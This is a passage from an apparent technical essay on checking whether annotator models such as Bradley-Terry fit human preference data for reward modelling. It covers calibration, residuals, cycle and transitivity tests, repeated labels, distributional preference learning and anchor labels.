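| The link is wrong and developers compare only some pairs | Can reverse choices |
| Compared answers differ in only a few ways, or annotators are nearly certain | Can reverse choices |
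| Careful and careless annotators judge different pairs | Can reverse choices |
| Developers pool annotators who want different things | Can reverse choices |
| The learner is wrong about which options a person considered | Can reverse choices |
| The learner assumes the wrong discount factor or effects of actions in a task with many steps | Can reverse choices |
| The language model is too limited to represent the best policy, and developers use DPO | Can reverse choices |

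## Testing whether the annotator model fits

A wrong annotator model may only change the scale of the rewards, or it may rank a worse answer first. Developers can't tell which has happened from the training loss. They can look for errors by comparing the model's predictions with judgments it wasn't fitted to. Each comparison tests only some of the assumptions, and several need data that preference datasets usually lack.

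### Predictions on held-out judgments

Calibration is the easiest check. Developers set some judgments aside, fit the reward model to the rest, and group the held-out pairs by predicted probability. Where the reward model gave an answer a 90% chance of winning, annotators should have picked it about 90% of the time. One judgment per pair is enough, because the check averages over many pairs. If annotators picked those answers only 80% of the time, the link function may be wrong, or the reward model may have overfitted its training data.

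Averaging can also hide errors. If annotators pick the favoured answer 99% of the time on half the pairs in a group and 81% on the other half, a model that predicts 90% for every pair will match the group's average but be wrong about each pair. A model can also be well calibrated on the pairs it was fitted to and wrong about others. In the earlier example where annotators answer at random 10% of the time, a model fitted only to A against B and B against C predicts exactly how often annotators pick each answer in those pairs. It then gives A a 99% chance against C, although annotators pick A 95% of the time.

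Developers can also compare the Bradley-Terry model's held-out likelihood with that of a freer model, which reads both answers together and predicts the choice without scoring each one. If the freer model predicts better, the Bradley-Terry model loses accuracy by giving every answer a single score and using a logistic link. Tang and colleagues' comparison of Elo with pair-by-pair methods was a test of this kind. A tie is weak evidence for Bradley-Terry, because a freer model needs more data and because averages hide rare errors. In the random-answer example, the wrong prediction for A against C adds 0.04 to the loss on each such judgment. If those judgments make up 1% of the held-out data, the average loss rises by only 0.0004.

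Residuals can show where the model's errors are. A residual is the recorded choice, coded 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. If the model fits, residuals should average about zero for every annotator, every criterion and every difference in length. In the coffee example with three temperatures, the pooled model gives cold a 50.5% chance against lukewarm. Annotator 1 picks cold 91% of the time and annotator 2 picks it 10% of the time, so their average residuals are about +40 and −40 percentage points. With 100 judgments from each, the standard errors are at most 5 points. The two averages cancel when the judgments are pooled, so developers can find them only if the dataset records who made each judgment.

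Residuals can be zero even when the reward model has learned to reward something developers never wanted. If annotators favour long answers, for example, the model can learn to score length, and the residuals by length then vanish. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal question about how changing one feature of an answer would affect the annotator's choice. Developers can test this by shortening an answer without changing its content and collecting new judgments.

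### Whether the gaps add up

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to C, and random answers break this rule.

Suppose developers have recorded gaps of 2.28 between A and B and 2.28 between B and C. If the gaps add up, A leads C by 4.56, and the chance that an annotator prefers C is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{4.56}}=1.0\%.$$

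If the annotator model is correct, about 2 of 200 judgments between A and C should favour C. If the true gaps are 3 and annotators answer at random 10% of the time, each judgment has a 5.2% chance of favouring C, so about 10 should. Developers who reject the model when six or more judgments favour C would reject a correct model about 2% of the time and detect the random answers about 95% of the time.

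That calculation treats the two gaps of 2.28 as exact, but developers have to estimate them.

| Judgments of A–B and of B–C | Standard error of the summed gap | 95% range for the summed gap | Dissents expected in 200 judgments of A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 each | 0.34 | 3.9 to 5.2 | 1 to 4 |
| 20 each | 1.09 | 2.4 to 6.7 | 0 to 16 |

Ten dissents would still be good evidence against the model with 200 judgments of each pair, but they would be unsurprising with only 20 judgments each for A–B and B–C. The test therefore requires about 600 judgments of three answers to a single prompt.

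Ordinary preference datasets can't support this test because most have only one judgment per pair, which makes the observed win rate 0 or 1 and the log-odds infinite. MultiPref has four judgments per pair, but that hardly helps.

Many datasets also have only two answers per prompt, which is too few to test the fit, because a reward model that can give any answer any score will fit any win rate on a single pair. With $m$ answers and a win rate for every pair, there are $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ independent checks, so two answers give none, three give one and four give three. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, which gives a comparison for every pair, but one person's ranking can't reveal the problem because the comparisons within it are always consistent.

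### Comparing cycles in opposite directions

Developers could avoid repeated pairs by spreading the test over many prompts. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly when a random process built from them is reversible, meaning that it behaves the same run forwards or backwards. For three answers, this requires

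$$P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ C)\,P(C\succ A)=P(B\succ A)\,P(C\succ B)\,P(A\succ C).$$

If three people each judge a different pair, the left side is the probability that their choices form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the probability of a cycle in the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions are equally common on every prompt, and therefore across the dataset.

Developers would need three answers to each prompt, one judgment of each pair, and a way to label the answers A, B and C that doesn't depend on those judgments. A reward model trained on other data could rank them. Suppose that for each of 1,000 prompts, the true reward gaps were 3 between A and B and 3 between B and C. Careful annotators would produce about two cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and about two in the reverse direction. If 10% of judgments were random, there would be about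 43 of the first kind and 8 of the second.

The result also depends on whether one person judges all three pairs. If each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, each one should produce cycles equally often in both directions, whatever other people like. In the version of the coffee example where annotator 1 makes 60% of the judgments, separate judges would produce cycles 13.6% of the time in one direction and 10.5% in the other. If one person judged all three pairs, both figures would be 0.9%. An imbalance that appears only with separate judges therefore suggests that it is caused by pooling rather than by the link. This assumes that people don't try to be consistent with earlier choices they remember.

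### Majority cycles beyond chance

A majority cycle is stronger evidence against a single reward. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then no model that predicts the higher-scoring answer will win at least half the time can fit, whatever its link function. Mohri and Zhong note that methods for handling cycles exist, but that using them effectively means abandoning reward modelling.

Some apparent cycles arise by chance. When three answers are equally good and each pair has an odd number of independent judgments, the majority verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time. Most tests therefore assume that preferences are transitive, meaning free of cycles, and require strong evidence to reject that assumption. A small dataset will usually pass such a test because it contains too little evidence to reveal a violation.

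*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the burden of proof by assuming at the start that transitivity fails. The test then calculates how much better the data fit without that assumption. If twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 4.23, developers can conclude that preferences are transitive, with about a 5% limit on the chance of concluding this wrongly in large samples.

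Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of judgments. The closest intransitive explanation is that A and C are really tied, because transitivity requires A to beat C if A beats B and B beats C. Ruling out a tie takes about 105 judgments per pair if the observed shares are exactly 60%, and about 420 if they are 55%.

Toyoda's simulations used 3, 10 or 15 options and 100 to 900 judgments per pair. In the hardest case, the test wrongly declared preferences transitive about 5% of the time. An earlier method, whose guarantee doesn't cover near-ties, made this error far more often there. However, it was generally better at confirming transitivity when every true preference was 55% to 45%.

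Fifteen options make 105 pairs, so even 100 judgments per pair adds up to 10,500, and Toyoda's theory requires the same number for every pair. Collecting that many is feasible for ranking 15 chatbots but not for testing the answers to each of thousands of prompts. Transitive preferences also don't establish that the Bradley-Terry model fits, since annotators who answer at random 10% of the time still choose the better answer more often than not on every pair.

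### Formal tests of the Bradley-Terry model

Makur and Singh test the Bradley-Terry model itself. They compare two hypotheses: that the choice probabilities follow some Bradley-Terry model, or that they differ from every such model by at least $\varepsilon$. The distance is roughly the typical error in a choice probability, averaged over pairs. If developers compare every pair of $n$ options $k$ times, the smallest deviation that a test can reliably detect scales as

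$$\varepsilon\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}.$$

Detecting a deviation half as large requires $nk$ to be four times as large. Developers can collect four times as many judgments per pair or include four times as many options. Adding options takes about 16 times as many judgments in total, because the number of pairs grows with $n^2$. With enough options, a few judgments per pair can suffice. The formula does not give an exact sample size because the theory does not specify the constant. In experiments, Makur and Singh set the test's threshold by shuffling the data.

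The statistic leaves out any pair with only one judgment, and no test can check pairs that nobody compared. The method therefore suits sports leagues and chatbot leaderboards, where the same competitors meet repeatedly. It is less suited to preference data, where each prompt has its own answers, usually only a few.

The test allows "A against B" to differ from "B against A", because home teams have an advantage in sport. The same feature could detect annotators who favour the answer on the left of the screen.

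Passing the test doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. Makur and Singh prove that a deviation of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ can make the ranking by their fitted scores differ from the Borda ranking. With a fixed number of judgments per pair, the smallest detectable deviation is of the same order. Their result doesn't contradict the Borda theorem, because they fit scores with a Markov chain rather than the usual loss. The distance also gives little weight to errors near certainty. A predicted choice rate of 99% and an actual rate of 95% differ by only 4 percentage points, but the corresponding reward gaps differ by 1.65.

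*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) sets up the same kind of test for any link function a developer chooses, again using only the pairs that annotators compared. If the test rejects that link, the developer still doesn't know which one is right.

### Asking again

Researchers can use repeated labels to test whether all raters share one reward. If they do, two answers from the same person to the same question should agree no more often than answers from two different people. The method in the earlier section on recovering groups converts the difference between these agreement rates into a measure of lasting disagreement.

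The other consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose point to different causes. An answer that changes after rewording suggests that the annotator formed an opinion on the spot, while one that changes after the two options are swapped suggests a careless choice.

By the 15-point standard, people rated similar items inconsistently in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. PRISM's median is far above its overall rate, so either people with many similar items were much more consistent than the typical annotator, or the median leaves some annotators out.

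Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person judge an item twice. Repeating even 100 pairs would help, because developers could then estimate how often people change their minds, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

Consistency checks miss people who consistently interpret the question differently than intended. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass every check that repeats an item, although the instructions meant something broader. To find such people, developers can interview annotators or look for items on which one group's answers don't fit the pattern of its other judgments.

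### Refitting on other pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model holds for the whole pool of annotators, developers should learn the same reward whichever pairs they collect, apart from sampling error. To test this, they can fit one reward model to pairs of answers from a single language model and another to pairs from several, then compare the reward gaps the two predict on a common set of answers. Raw scores aren't directly comparable because the data determine them only up to a constant for each prompt. In the example with 10% random answers, the fitted gap between A and C ranged from 2.90 to 4.56, depending on which pairs annotators had compared.

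Rewards can also differ because the dataset is small or the network is limited. Training twice on different samples of the same kind of pairs, from different random starting points, shows how much variation to expect.

A change in who judges the pairs causes a different problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask a chatbot specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like detailed answers. A reward model fitted to their judgments may score jargon highly, and refitting it on other people's questions could give the opposite result even though nobody's preferences had changed.

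Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes this link between annotators and questions. Without random assignment, developers can record each person's expertise and compare answers within groups, but this only works if experts also judge some ordinary answers and other users judge some specialised ones. Such overlap is scarce when people write their own prompts and often only one person judges each pair.

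Developers can test the training procedure on simulated annotators whose preferences are known. If a reward model can't recover a known reward from simulated annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the dataset is too small or something is wrong with the network or its training. Developers can then add a fault, such as 10% random answers, and see whether their checks detect it with the amount of data they have. If a check misses the fault in simulation, passing that check with real data is weak evidence that the fault is absent. But simulations can't show which faults real annotators have.

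### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a probability distribution over possible scores instead of a single score. The spread is meant to represent differences between annotators, criteria or other unrecorded conditions rather than uncertainty from limited data, so it needn't shrink as the dataset grows.

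In one version, the scores of answer $a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$. The model draws one score for each answer independently, and the higher score wins. If A is the recorded winner, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2+s(B)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. Raising A's standard deviation to 2 lowers that to 69%.

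A categorical version uses evenly spaced scores $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and learns a probability for each. Its loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i,j}p(u_i\mid A)\,p(u_j\mid B)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is higher than $u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can represent an answer that half of annotators love and half dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with a measure of explained variance:

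$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}.$$

A value near 1 means the text of the answers accounts for nearly all the variation in scores, and a low value means much of the variation comes from something else. In a simulation with options from 0 to 1, where a hidden coin flip affected only options of 0.8 or above, DPL correctly gave those options wide distributions.

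They then tested DPL on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained models on each half and on the combined data, with no labels in the combined data showing which criterion applied to each comparison.

| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
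| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. But one version gave an $r^2$ of 0.53 for combined data and the other gave the same value for a single criterion, so developers need to compare a dataset's value with those from similar data and the same version. They also can't tell the cause from a low value alone, because random mistakes and real disagreement both widen the distributions.

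Siththaranjan and colleagues also collected safe and unsafe answers to adversarial prompts, written to get harmful answers from chatbots. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the unsafe answer, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on harmless prompts. The risk-averse versions scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
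|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, combined data | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without risk aversion, both DPL versions did worse than the standard model, so the improvement came from risk aversion. Training on harmlessness alone gave a much lower rate of 3.7%, so developers who know which criterion each annotator used would probably do better to fit separate rewards and combine them deliberately. These percentages describe the preferences of reward models from 2023, not the behaviour of chatbots tuned on them.

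Risk aversion also penalises any answer that divides people, even when their disagreement is no reason to avoid the answer. In the college example, it would penalise telling students about the Pell Grant.

### Whether comparisons can identify a variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons can't identify both the mean and the variance of a reward. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

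These two changes don't harm DPL by themselves, because neither affects $r^2$ or the risk-averse ranking. But annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. Suppose each of two prompts has two answers with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. Then $r^2$ is 0.50. Adding 4 to both means on one prompt raises it to 0.83 without changing any predicted choice. So $r^2$ calculated over many prompts depends partly on score levels that the comparisons don't determine.

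DPL also assumes that the two scores in a comparison vary independently. They may instead be correlated, for instance if some annotators like every answer more than other annotators do. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, once scores can be correlated, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities. Suppose the means have a variance of 1, and each answer's scores also have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated between answers. Then $r^2$ is 0.50. If the score variance were 2 and the correlation 0.5, the choice probabilities would stay the same but $r^2$ would be 0.33.

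The drop on HH-RLHF is still informative, because the researchers knew they had mixed two criteria and saw the expected result in both versions. On a new dataset, a low $r^2$ is a reason to investigate rather than a measurement of disagreement.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to collect anchor labels, which rate single answers against two fixed thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$. These could separate bad answers from acceptable ones and acceptable answers from good ones. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that an answer passes each threshold, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

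$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

With the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" set at 0 and 1, an answer that 84% of people call at least acceptable and 50% call good has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that only 69% call at least acceptable and 50% call good has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The labels therefore show that people disagree more about the second answer, provided that everyone uses the thresholds in the same way and scores follow a normal distribution.

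In simulation, Fang and colleagues used anchors to recover both the mean and the variance, which comparison-only methods failed to do. They also report better reward models and better tuning on four datasets with divided preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But existing datasets lacked suitable labels, so Fang and colleagues generated labels by applying thresholds to scores from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. A threshold applied to one score per answer doesn't show how much people disagree about that answer. Some of the improvement may come from the extra quality information in those scores rather than from a better estimate of human disagreement.

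Other results on reward distributions are mixed. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frick in which a normal model with learned variances performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that a categorical model, which can also use labels of good, normal or bad, improved accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Adding those labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. These are improvements in prediction and don't replicate the 2023 comparison of $r^2$ across datasets.

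### What a good fit can't show

Pooled judgments from annotators with opposite tastes can fit a single-annotator model perfectly, as the three-temperature coffee data do. No test that uses only those pooled frequencies could then reject the model, however many judgments developers collected. So a good fit doesn't show that the annotator model is right, although a bad fit does show that something is wrong with the annotator model, the reward model or the training.

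A single annotator's choices can be just as ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators whose choices depend on the reward difference, on how much attention they pay to it, and on a default that they would favour without thinking. If $\ell$ is the observed log-odds of A over B, any rewards $v$ and any amount of attention $b\ge 0$ fit the data exactly once the default is set to

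$$\eta=\ell-b\,(v_A-v_B).$$

Suppose annotators pick A 80% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.39. A may be better by 1.39, with full attention ($b=1$) and no default, or it may be worse by 1, with a default of 2.39 in its favour, perhaps because it is longer. Both explanations predict the same choices, so more data of the same kind, a larger network or a prior belief about the rewards can't settle which is right.

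Even a correct annotator model can leave the best policy undetermined, as Knox and colleagues showed for choices based on collected reward. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) likewise treats as separate questions which reward developers learn from a dataset and whether a high reward leads to good results.

Telling these explanations apart requires another kind of data. The easiest addition is a stable anonymous ID for each annotator, which takes almost no effort to record and shows which judgments came from the same person.

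| What developers want to know | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| Do annotators want different things? | Several judgments per person, linked by an anonymous label, or each person's favourite among three or more answers |
| Is a disagreement lasting or accidental? | The same person's judgment of the same pair on two occasions |
| Is the link logistic? | Many judgments of all three pairs among three answers, or one judgment of each pair on many prompts |
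| Do annotators respond to length itself? | New judgments after changing only the length |
| Do annotators interpret the criterion in the same way? | Interviews, or judgments of the same pairs under more specific instructions |
| Did annotators see enough to judge the work? | A record of what they saw, and direct checks of a sample of the work |
| Does an 80% choice rate mean that people want A 80% of the time? | Judgments of whole sets of outputs that contain A in different proportions |
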